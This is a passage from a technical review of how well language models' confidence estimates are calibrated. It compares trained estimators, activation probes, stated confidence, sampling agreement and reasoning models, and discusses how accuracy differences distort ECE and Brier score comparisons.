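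Platt scaling should keep the better ranking that answer probability gives while bringing confidence to the right level. In this study, however, its ECE still rose from 0.10 on SciQ to 0.28 on PopQA. Its Brier score on NQ was 0.27, worse than the 0.25 from assigning every answer a confidence of 0.5, which again suggests a poor fit.

### APRICOT: learning from groups of similar questions

A mark of 0 or 1 is a crude training target if the aim is a probability. With APRICOT, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, replaced it with the model's accuracy on similar questions. The procedure needs only the text of questions and answers:

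1. The language model answers the training questions, and a marker checks the answers.
2. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar questions.
3. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring questions. A group can have as few as three members.
4. The share of correct answers in a group becomes the target for every question in it.
5. A small language model, DeBERTaV3, reads each question and answer, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the target.

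If the model gets three of five questions about volcanoes right, all five have a target of 0.6, including the two it got wrong. The idea comes from ECE, but APRICOT groups answers by topic instead of confidence and trains the estimator on each group's accuracy. The drawback is that right and wrong answers in the same group have the same target, so the estimator mostly learns how hard a question is. Ulmer and colleagues found that the estimator performed respectably even when given only the question, though adding the answer helped.

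They tested it on Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, both long outdated, with 12,000 training questions per set. The table gives Brier scores, with a last column for the constant base rate, calculated from the accuracy:

| Setting | Accuracy | APRICOT | Answer probability | Stated percentage | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, CoQA | 44% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 55% | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
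| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 58% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 85% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

APRICOT had the lowest Brier score in every setting, but its advantage over always predicting the base rate shrank from about 0.07 at 44% accuracy to about 0.01 at 85%. Training on group targets instead of 0/1 marks lowered the Brier score by 0.01 to 0.02 throughout.

The paper's ECE figures look less favourable to APRICOT, and some of them can't be right. The paper reports an ECE of 0.06 and a Brier score of 0.48 for Vicuna's stated percentages on CoQA after step-by-step reasoning. With an ECE that small, the Brier score would have to be below 0.4.

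### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations, instead of its text, as input. While processing a prompt, a language model represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A linear probe uses one of these lists as x in the logistic regression above.

The activations carry some information about correctness before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a linear probe on the last token of a programming task that predicts whether the model's first attempt will pass the tests. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random splits of the data. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe was not merely detecting long tasks.

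More complex probes can be less well calibrated than simple ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several probe designs on five open models, with 600 training and 400 test examples per subject area. Logistic regression had the lowest calibration error for predicting correctness. Small neural networks had much higher calibration error in every area, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

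The two probes in the first table fit this pattern. P(IK) is linear and reads the last token of the question, while SAPLMA is a neural network and reads the last token of the answer. SAPLMA has the higher AUROC on all four sets and also the higher ECE. Since the probes differ in both their design and the token they read, SAPLMA's higher ECE could be due to overfitting or to something else.

### One model at many accuracy levels

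Translated questions are a useful test because the same model can be far more accurate in one language than in another. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a multiple-choice test in 15 languages. Llama 3 answered 61% of the questions correctly in English and 27% in Yoruba. Aya, a model built for many languages, answered 57% correctly in English and 26% in Yoruba.

Normally only a model's last layer produces token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same output step to the earlier layers and recorded the probability each gave the model's final answer. For most languages other than English, one of the later intermediate layers was better calibrated than the last.

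Their best method selects, for each language, the layers that beat the last one on labelled validation answers, and averages their predictions. It can then add a recalibration for that language. The method trains no new network, but it depends on labelled answers in every language. One of the recalibrations is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as confidence rises. Results on separate test questions were:

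| Method | Llama 3 ECE | Llama 3 Brier | Aya ECE | Aya Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.244 | 0.305 |
| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.154 | 0.238 |
| Last layer, one isotonic regression for all | 0.202 | 0.226 | 0.092 | 0.220 |
| Layers chosen per language | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.114 | 0.227 |
| The same, isotonic regression per language | 0.031 | 0.205 | 0.035 | 0.215 |

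A single correction helped Aya, which was overconfident in every language, but did little for Llama 3, whose calibration errors varied by language. A correction can be right for the answers overall and still wrong for each language, so labelled answers help most when they come from the group the estimator will be used on.

The large fall in Llama 3's ECE should be read with some caution. At these accuracies, an ECE of 0.224 should come with a Brier score of around 0.27, not 0.230, so the ECE probably overstates the last layer's miscalibration. Aya's ECE and Brier score are consistent with each other, and a single isotonic regression on its last layer achieved most of the improvement in Brier score. The comparison also favours the intermediate layers, because only they received a separate correction for each language.

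Recalibration carries over well to held-out answers from the same distribution. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) split an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, into halves and fitted Platt scaling on one. ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.091 on the fitted half and from 0.183 to 0.090 on the other. The remaining error is nearly the same on both halves, so it comes from the shape of the fitted curve rather than overfitting. But a random split gives both halves the same kinds of questions and nearly the same accuracy, which is not guaranteed in deployment.

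### New question sets and new models

Tests on unfamiliar questions give weaker results. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a linear probe trained on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, using activations from before the model answers. On other question sets except GSM8K, the probe was better than classifiers trained on the question text at distinguishing questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong, although one of the classifiers had done slightly better on TriviaQA. No method predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes worked reasonably well on new question sets within a subject, especially in mathematics, but not consistently when the subject changed.

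Transfer to a new model can work better. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether other models' answers were correct. They trained it on about 10,000 MMLU answers from each of eight models, giving it the answering model's name, the question and the full response. On answers from Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight, the estimator's ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own judgement of its answers, read from its token probabilities.

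Training on many models also improved the ranking of answers. The shared estimator's AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of separate estimators, each trained on one of the eight models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is largely a general skill and that a model has little special knowledge of its own errors. Part of their evidence is that Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B did equally well, at about 78%, at predicting success from the question alone. But Llama's accuracy on MMLU was also 78%, so always predicting success would have scored about as well on Llama's answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge.

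The shared estimator transferred less well to a new question set. It could still tell better answers from worse ones, with a higher AUROC than an estimator trained on the new set, but its confidence scores were at the wrong level, so its calibration was worse. After Xiao and colleagues recalibrated it on 5% of the new data, or roughly 700 labelled answers, its ECE matched that of the estimator trained on the new set.

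### When accuracy changes after training

The main objection to trained estimators is that their average confidence can stop matching the model's accuracy. They learn how often a particular model answers a particular set of questions correctly, and that rate goes out of date when a developer upgrades the model or users ask different kinds of questions.

If a model is right 60% of the time, an estimator trained on its answers can give every answer a confidence of 0.60 and have an ECE of zero. If the same estimator is then used on a new model that is right 85% of the time, it is underconfident and its ECE rises to 0.25.

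Under one assumption, a developer can repair the level without retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

P(correct | s) / P(wrong | s) = [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] × [a / (1 − a)]

where a is the overall accuracy. If correct answers still receive the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong answers, the first bracket on the right stays the same. Only the accuracy odds change, so the correction is

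new odds = old odds × [a_new / (1 − a_new)] / [a_old / (1 − a_old)]

In the example, the factor is (0.85 / 0.15) / (0.60 / 0.40), or about 3.78. Multiplying by this factor raises the odds for a confidence of 0.60 from 1.5 to 5.67, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.85. If an estimator's scores vary, the adjustment preserves their ranking, with 0.30 becoming 0.62 and 0.90 becoming 0.97. The only new information needed is the new accuracy.

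The assumption often fails. Suppose half the questions are common and half obscure, and the old model gets 80% and 40% of them right. An estimator that has learned these two rates is perfectly calibrated for the old model. A new model gets 90% and 80% right, or 85% overall. The correction changes 0.80 to 0.94 and 0.40 to 0.72. ECE falls from 0.25 to 0.06, but the estimator still underestimates accuracy on obscure questions because the new model improved most on those.

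In other cases the correction makes calibration worse. Suppose the old model stays in use and the share of common questions rises from 50% to 90%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, but confidences of 0.80 and 0.40 are still exactly right for the two kinds of question. The correction would raise them to 0.89 and 0.58, increasing the ECE from 0 to about 0.10. A developer can avoid this by first comparing mean confidence with accuracy on recent answers. Here both are 76%, so mean confidence needs no correction.

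### Rewording the prompt or the answer

An estimator can also be unreliable when accuracy stays the same, if its score depends on wording. Xia and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- **Robustness** to prompts. They worded the instruction in ten ways, kept the cases where the answer had the same meaning, and measured how much its confidence varied. The score is 1 minus the average standard deviation.
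- **Stability** across answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the same score within the largest group of answers that shared a meaning.
- **Sensitivity** to meaning. They measured how much more confidence differed between the largest and smallest groups than within the largest. A higher value means that the score responds more to what the answer says.

The ranges below cover the four question sets:

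| Estimator | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calib-1 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.06–0.07 |
| P(IK) | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Attention score | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Answer probability | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |

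SAPLMA does worst when only the wording changes. P(IK) takes only the question as input, so it necessarily fails the sensitivity test completely. Calib-1 also takes the answer as input, but its confidence estimate hardly changes with the answer.

On the question of which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, SAPLMA gave Llama 3.3 70B's answer "Concave lens" a confidence of 0.07 and the same model's answer "Concave" 1.00, although both are correct. Xia and colleagues suspect that SAPLMA's reliance on the final token makes it vulnerable to such small changes in wording. P(IK) gave every answer 0.90, right or wrong. Calib-1 gave the wrong answer, "Convex", 0.87, more than it gave either correct one.

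High sensitivity is not always good, because the measure ignores whether confidence moved in the right direction. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, an estimator that picked 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities based on the question's difficulty, scored 0.18, the same as SAPLMA's average. SAPLMA's sensitivity does partly reflect correctness, since it was 0.27 when one group of answers was correct and the other wrong, and 0.17 when both were correct or both wrong. Calib-1's sensitivity was nearly the same in the two cases, at 0.08 and 0.07.

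Low sensitivity to the answer matters more for some uses than others. Another simulated estimator used only the exact difficulty of each question, not the answer, and still reached an AUROC of 0.83 with an ECE of 0.01. Such an estimator can help decide which questions to send to a human, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. The tests covered short factual answers in English, which give a classifier little information, so trained estimators may be more sensitive to the answer when answers are longer.

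Comparing a model's answers across different wordings can also provide a confidence estimate without labelled answers. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) had models complete factual statements in five wordings and averaged the confidence in the chosen answer, counting a wording as zero if it led to a different answer. For Gemma 3 12B, this reduced calibration error from 0.193 to 0.053, measured with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

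## The case for stated confidence and agreement between samples

A developer who starts using a new language model often has no labelled answers to train an estimator on, and the company that sells access to the model may reveal neither its activations nor its token probabilities. Stated confidence and sampling agreement still work because they need only the model's text, and they don't have to be retrained for each new model. Supporters add that newer models give better confidence scores. If so, poor results from older models, such as stated confidence finishing last in the comparison of 192 settings, may not apply to current ones.

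The early evidence was mixed. Kim and Kang summarise three comparisons, all of long-outdated models. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from sampled answers. In 2024, Shiyu Ni and colleagues found that answer probability was better on less common questions, and Miao Xiong and colleagues found that sampling agreement was better than stated confidence.

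### Numbers and hedges in 80 models

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared three estimators on 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the multiple-choice test MMLU. A single prompt asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, hedging words if it was uncertain, and a confidence from 0 to 100. Each response therefore gave three scores:

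- **Answer probability**, calculated over the whole response.
- **Stated confidence**, the number the model wrote.
- **Hedging**, a rating from 0 to 1 of how certain the response sounded. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave this rating after the researchers had removed the number.

Hedging did best on average, with an expected calibration error (ECE) and an AUROC each roughly 10% better than the next-best method's, but it led less often as model accuracy rose. It had the lowest ECE in roughly five out of six models that were right at most half the time, and in about two out of three models between 50 and 70% accuracy. Of 22 models above 70% accuracy with all three scores, hedging was best for 11, answer probability for 10 and the stated number for one.

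Hedging probably does well at low accuracy because its scores are lower. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered 25% of the questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.66 for stated confidence and 0.36 for hedging. If both scores were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.91 and 0.61. Small models also often ignored the requested format or gave no clear answer. Llama 4 Maverick tended to rate such responses as uncertain, and many were wrong, so hedging separated right from wrong answers well for a reason that has little to do with the models' self-assessment.

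Tao and colleagues also found that high accuracy does not guarantee good confidence estimates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 had similar accuracies, 79% and 77%, but their ECEs for hedging were 0.166 and 0.097. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was right 91.5% of the time, yet its hedging had an AUROC of only 0.60. The paper's main example is less convincing because the text describes the largest Qwen3 model as well calibrated despite an accuracy of 67%, but the results table lists its accuracy as 88%, among the highest of all.

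### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, provide the best evidence that newer models assess themselves better. When Qwen3-8B answered in its reasoning mode, the ECE of its hedging fell from 0.299 to 0.068. But its accuracy also rose from 59% to 84%, which would have reduced the ECE of any confidence score that stayed high.

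Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, largely avoided this problem by including factual questions on which reasoning changes accuracy little. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six question sets. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. These are the results for three pairs on two sets of factual questions, with the reasoning model second in each pair:

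| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 72% | 0.129 | 52% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 73% | 0.042 | 49% | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | 81% | 0.084 | 64% | 0.246 |
| GLM-Z1 | 82% | 0.029 | 57% | 0.209 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 72% | 0.130 | 51% | 0.302 |
| EXAONE Deep | 69% | 0.104 | 45% | 0.288 |

GLM-Z1 is the clearest case. On NonambigQA it was less accurate than GLM-4, which should raise an overconfident model's ECE, but its ECE was lower and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643). Better accuracy therefore cannot explain the improvement. Calibration error still depends heavily on accuracy, though. Every reasoning model in the table has a much higher ECE on the harder set, and R1-Distill-Qwen rarely gave a confidence below 55%.

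To find out which part of the reasoning helps, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and asked for a new answer and confidence. Removing the passages in which the model assessed its own confidence raised ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retracted raised ECE to 0.161, with accuracy unchanged at 73%. Ordinary models were better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning, and GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Forcing a reasoning model to reason longer did not reliably improve calibration.

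Later studies found that more reasoning can make calibration worse. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models and reported that they often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong. The researchers then varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more.

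Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals mean confidence. Longer reasoning, from low to high effort, raised mean confidence in these wrong answers by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) found that larger reasoning budgets consistently worsened calibration when models judged how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Access to a search engine helped far more than extra reasoning, which suggests that the models lacked information.

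These results are compatible with those of Yoon et al., who compared models that reason with models that do not, whereas Mei et al. and Lacombe et al. compared less reasoning with more. Reasoning can help a model notice competing answers, but if the model lacks the relevant fact, further reasoning may only add support for a guess.

Reasoning also weakens the main alternative, answer probability. By the time a model writes its answer, the chain of thought has usually determined it, so the answer's tokens have a high probability whether or not the answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports this inflation in models that answer questions about images, and finds no systematic inflation in sampling agreement. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), recalibrated answer probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence for every model that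 did not reason. Among reasoning models, stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of seven comparisons.

Reasoning models also use more of the values on the confidence scale. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91% of the confidences stated by ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. The reasoning models' confidence correlated more strongly with correctness.

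### When agreement works

Sampling agreement is a good estimate of correctness only if the model repeats right answers more often than wrong ones.

Tao and colleagues tested it on seven Qwen3 models without reasoning mode. They drew ten more answers to each question and used the share that matched the original answer:

| Model | Accuracy | Hedging ECE | Agreement ECE | Hedging AUROC | Agreement AUROC |
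|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.356 | 0.334 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 0.337 | 0.299 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 0.328 | 0.258 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 0.299 | 0.226 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 0.247 | 0.178 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 0.243 | 0.155 | 0.748 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 0.218 | 0.082 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Agreement had a lower ECE than hedging, answer probability or stated confidence for all seven models. As model accuracy rose, agreement became steadily better at separating right from wrong answers, while hedging became slightly worse. By AUROC, hedging was better for the three least accurate models and agreement for the three most accurate, and the two were almost equal for the middle model, which had 59% accuracy.

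Repeated mistakes can produce this pattern. If a model answers "Sydney" all ten times it is asked for the capital of Australia, agreement is 1 but the answer is wrong. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions repeatedly. On some questions a model always gives the right answer, on some it always gives the same wrong answer, and on the rest its answers vary. Suppose also that agreement is 0.2 and accuracy is 20% on the questions where answers vary, so agreement is perfectly calibrated there.

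| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40 | 85 |
| Always the same mistake | 30 | 5 |
| Scattered answers | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 46% | 87% |
| ECE of agreement | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The weaker model has an agreement of 1 on 70 questions and gets 40 of them right. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is 30/70, and the group contains 70% of the questions, so ECE is 0.7 × 30/70 = 0.30. In this example, ECE equals the share of questions on which the model repeats a mistake. AUROC depends on the share of errors that are repeated, which is 30 of 54 for the weaker model and 5 of 13 for the stronger one. More samples would not help, because the model would keep repeating the same mistakes.

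At very high accuracy, agreement also saturates. A strong model gives the same answer to most questions every time, and no score can exceed 1, so agreement can't rank a repeated mistake below a right answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, provide a real example. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash on 99 general-knowledge questions and measured agreement with three further answers:

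| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence AUROC | Agreement AUROC | Stated confidence ECE | Agreement ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 91% | 0.956 | 0.765 | 0.029 | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 0.937 | 0.790 | 0.048 | 0.144 |

DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them all three further answers repeated the mistake. If all its correct answers were unanimous too, ranking by agreement would put the other five errors below every correct answer and tie the four unanimous errors with the correct answers. AUROC would then be (5 + 4 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.78, close to the actual 0.765. The model's stated confidence could still separate some of those four errors from the correct answers.

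This is the best result for stated confidence in a current model, but it is based on only nine errors for one model and eight for the other. Moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change AUROC by more than 0.1. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to agreement, because three samples allow only four possible scores and the rule for matching answers was strict. The rule marked several correct answers wrong because of their wording, and Meyer and colleagues corrected these after checking the apparent errors by hand. The rule may also have counted reworded answers as disagreement, which would help explain Claude's high ECE.

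Averaging the two scores did not reliably help. AUROC rose to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash and fell to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5, and both changes could be due to chance.

### Twice the resolution at ten times the cost

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, October 2026) found the opposite ranking at low accuracy. The researchers tested five small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three of mathematics, using 500 questions for each of the 30 combinations, or cells. To measure agreement, they sampled ten answers to each question, which takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer.

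Not every cell had usable scores of every kind, so the main comparison covers 842 test questions from ten cells. It includes a linear probe on the model's activations that Ghosh and colleagues had trained to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. Resolution is another name for the discrimination term in the split of the Brier score, and higher is better:

| Estimator | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
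|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Linear probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement between samples had twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score, but its ECE was also twice as high. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate. For comparison, giving every answer a confidence of 28%, the overall accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.202.

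The low ECE of stated confidence also depended on labelled answers, which Ghosh and colleagues used to recalibrate it for each cell. In nine of the ten cells, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.5. When they asked the models for a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the replies across the whole study were 90 or higher. Without labelled answers, a developer would have had only the raw stated confidence, which was far above the models' accuracy.

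The study does not establish whether agreement still outperforms stated confidence as accuracy rises. Ghosh and colleagues compare the two only across all ten cells combined. They show the cells' accuracies only in a chart, apart from giving a range of 13 to 59% for five of the mathematics cells. The twofold advantage is therefore a result for small, often inaccurate models. It doesn't contradict the opposite result that Meyer and colleagues found above 90% accuracy with different models, questions and numbers of samples.

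### The same answer under a different prompt

The main objection to stated confidence is that the number can change while the answer stays the same, in which case the number partly reflects the question's wording.

Kim and Kang tested this by supplying an answer and having the model write only the probability that it was correct. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, replacing one correct form with another raised the average confidence by 0.114. A correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs it got less. Models also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions.

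*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

Changing the response format can have an even larger effect. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the three were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07, far below the 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a stable measure. The third format gave 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Answering pays whenever

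p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3

A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. These were small models, and nearly all their stated confidences were close to the top of the scale, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation.

Current models seem steadier when the wording changes but the format does not. In *Look It Up* (2025), the scores GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet gave under two similar instructions had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But a correlation ignores any shift in the overall level, and even small changes can matter if a program acts on a threshold. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, once in other words and once as the probability of being wrong. The confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4 to 9% of answers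 crossed a threshold of 0.8. A system that sends answers below 0.8 to a reviewer would therefore treat up to 90 of every 1,000 answers differently because of the wording.

Answer probability is at least as sensitive to the prompt as stated confidence is. Kim and Kang measured the probability of the same answers after the bare question and after the original prompt. Stated confidence for those answers had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than that of answer probability after the bare question but not after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context reversed whether stated confidence or answer probability had the lower ECE, by margins too large to attribute to chance.

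Accuracy affected these reversals because the original prompt produces much higher scores, which are closer to the accuracy of a model that is often right. Answer probability was better calibrated after the original prompt than after the bare question in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the combinations with accuracy below 50%.

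## The case that accuracy distorts calibration comparisons

Several of the findings so far compare two models, such as a large and a small one, or one that reasons before answering and one that does not. Usually one of the two is also more accurate. Yang and colleagues argue that such comparisons can mislead, because expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score depend on a model's accuracy as well as on how it assigns confidence. The simplest case is a model that gives every answer the same confidence, but the same thing happens when confidence varies.

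Suppose two models assign confidence in exactly the same way. Their mean confidence is μ₁ on correct answers and μ₀ on wrong ones, and they differ only in their accuracy, a. If both are overconfident in every bin, then

ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

Suppose two models both have a mean confidence of μ₁ = 0.95 when right and μ₀ = 0.85 when wrong. If one is 50% accurate and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.40 and 0.13. The more accurate model seems about three times better calibrated, although both are equally confident in their right answers and in their wrong ones.

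Real models show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of models on five question sets and plotted the difference in ECE against the difference in accuracy. Across the 40 points, the correlation was −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the larger its lead in calibration tended to be. Some pairs share a model, so the points are not fully independent. The correlation also doesn't prove that accuracy alone produced the lead in calibration, since more accurate models may also assess themselves better. Separating the two explanations requires comparing the models at the same accuracy.

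### Three ways to equalise accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose three controls.

**Instance-aligned** comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models have the same accuracy on the remaining questions, and the analyst calculates ECE or the Brier score for each model. In the reported experiments, the filter kept between 55% and 93% of the questions, with a median of 78%.

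**Distribution-aligned** comparison keeps every question but gives the more accurate model's answers new weights, so that its accuracy matches the other model's. If the stronger model has accuracy a_A and the weaker one a_B, the weights are

correct answers: a_B / a_A

wrong answers: (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A)

To adjust a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, the analyst counts each correct answer 0.667 times and each wrong answer 4 times. Out of 100 answers, the 90 correct ones then have a total weight of 60 and the 10 wrong ones a total weight of 40. The analyst leaves the confidence scores unchanged and uses these weights to recalculate each bin's accuracy and mean confidence.

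**Candidate-aligned** comparison pools both models' answers to a question and has each model give a confidence for every answer in the pool, so both judge the same material. It differs slightly from the other two controls because it measures how well a model judges answers that may not be its own. It can also reveal whether a model favours its own answers.

The controls can change a result completely. Qwen3-8B answered 38.5% of LiveBench's reasoning problems correctly without its thinking mode and 77.0% with it. These are the ECEs of its stated confidence:

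| Comparison | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.554 | 0.160 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.551 | 0.534 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.191 | 0.385 |

Thinking doubled the model's accuracy. If its stated confidence was too high throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 0.94 without thinking to 0.93 with it. The model appears far better calibrated with thinking in the raw figures, but this advantage disappears on questions with the same outcome, almost disappears after reweighting, and becomes a large disadvantage when both versions judge the same answers.

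### How often the ranking reverses

In a ranking reversal, one model has the better raw score but the other has the better score after a control. Yang and colleagues looked for reversals between small and large models, and between thinking and non-thinking modes. The size comparison used Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI (20 and 120 billion). The thinking comparison used Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and GPT-OSS at high and low reasoning effort.

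The questions came from two factual sets, FreshQA (600 questions) and TriviaQA (1,500), and three sets that need more reasoning: GPQA Diamond (198), LiveBench (200) and the computer science, chemistry and physics parts of MMLU-Pro (2,841). Each model's confidence was measured in three ways: stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten sampled answers.

In comparisons of small with large models, between 0 and 53% of the rankings reversed, depending on the control, the measure and the source of confidence. Each setting had only 15 comparisons (three model pairs on five question sets), so 53% is 8 reversals. In comparisons of thinking with non-thinking, the highest reversal rate was 65%, for sampling agreement under the candidate-aligned control. With stated confidence, reweighting reversed up to 60% of the rankings, and the instance-aligned control reversed up to 50%.

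The 120 cases are the combinations of model pair, question set and confidence score. The model with the lower raw ECE stayed ahead under all three controls in only 28.3% of cases. This figure makes reversals look more common than they are, because a case is excluded if any one of the three controls reverses the ranking. Across both measures and all three controls, the ranking reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons (37%).

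Many of these reversals are also between models whose scores hardly differ. When Yang and colleagues redrew the questions at random 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 reversals persisted in at least 95% of the draws. They also applied a stricter test, which counts a reversal only if the raw and controlled differences are both clearly distinguishable from zero and have opposite signs. For ECE, 31 of the 120 cases (26%) passed this test for at least one control, as did 45 (38%) for the Brier score. These rates are still a serious problem for studies that report only raw rankings, but they are far below the 72% from the simple count.

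Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 10 percentage points of each other, so raw comparisons between models of similar accuracy are fairly safe. Beyond 10 points, reversals did not become steadily more common as the difference grew.

The problem also occurs with partial credit. In a smaller test with 500 programming tasks, where the score was the share of test cases passed, the raw ECE of stated confidence was 0.080 lower for the larger Qwen2.5 model than for the smaller one. After reweighting, it was 0.085 lower for the smaller model.

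### Two calibrated models

A control for accuracy should leave a perfectly calibrated model alone. Reweighting doesn't.

A model that always reports a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero. So does a model that always reports 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Reweighting the first model's answers to 60% accuracy, with a weight of 0.667 on correct answers and 4 on wrong ones, leaves its confidence at 0.9 and raises its ECE to 0.3. The second model still has an ECE of zero, so it appears better calibrated, although neither model had any calibration error before the reweighting.

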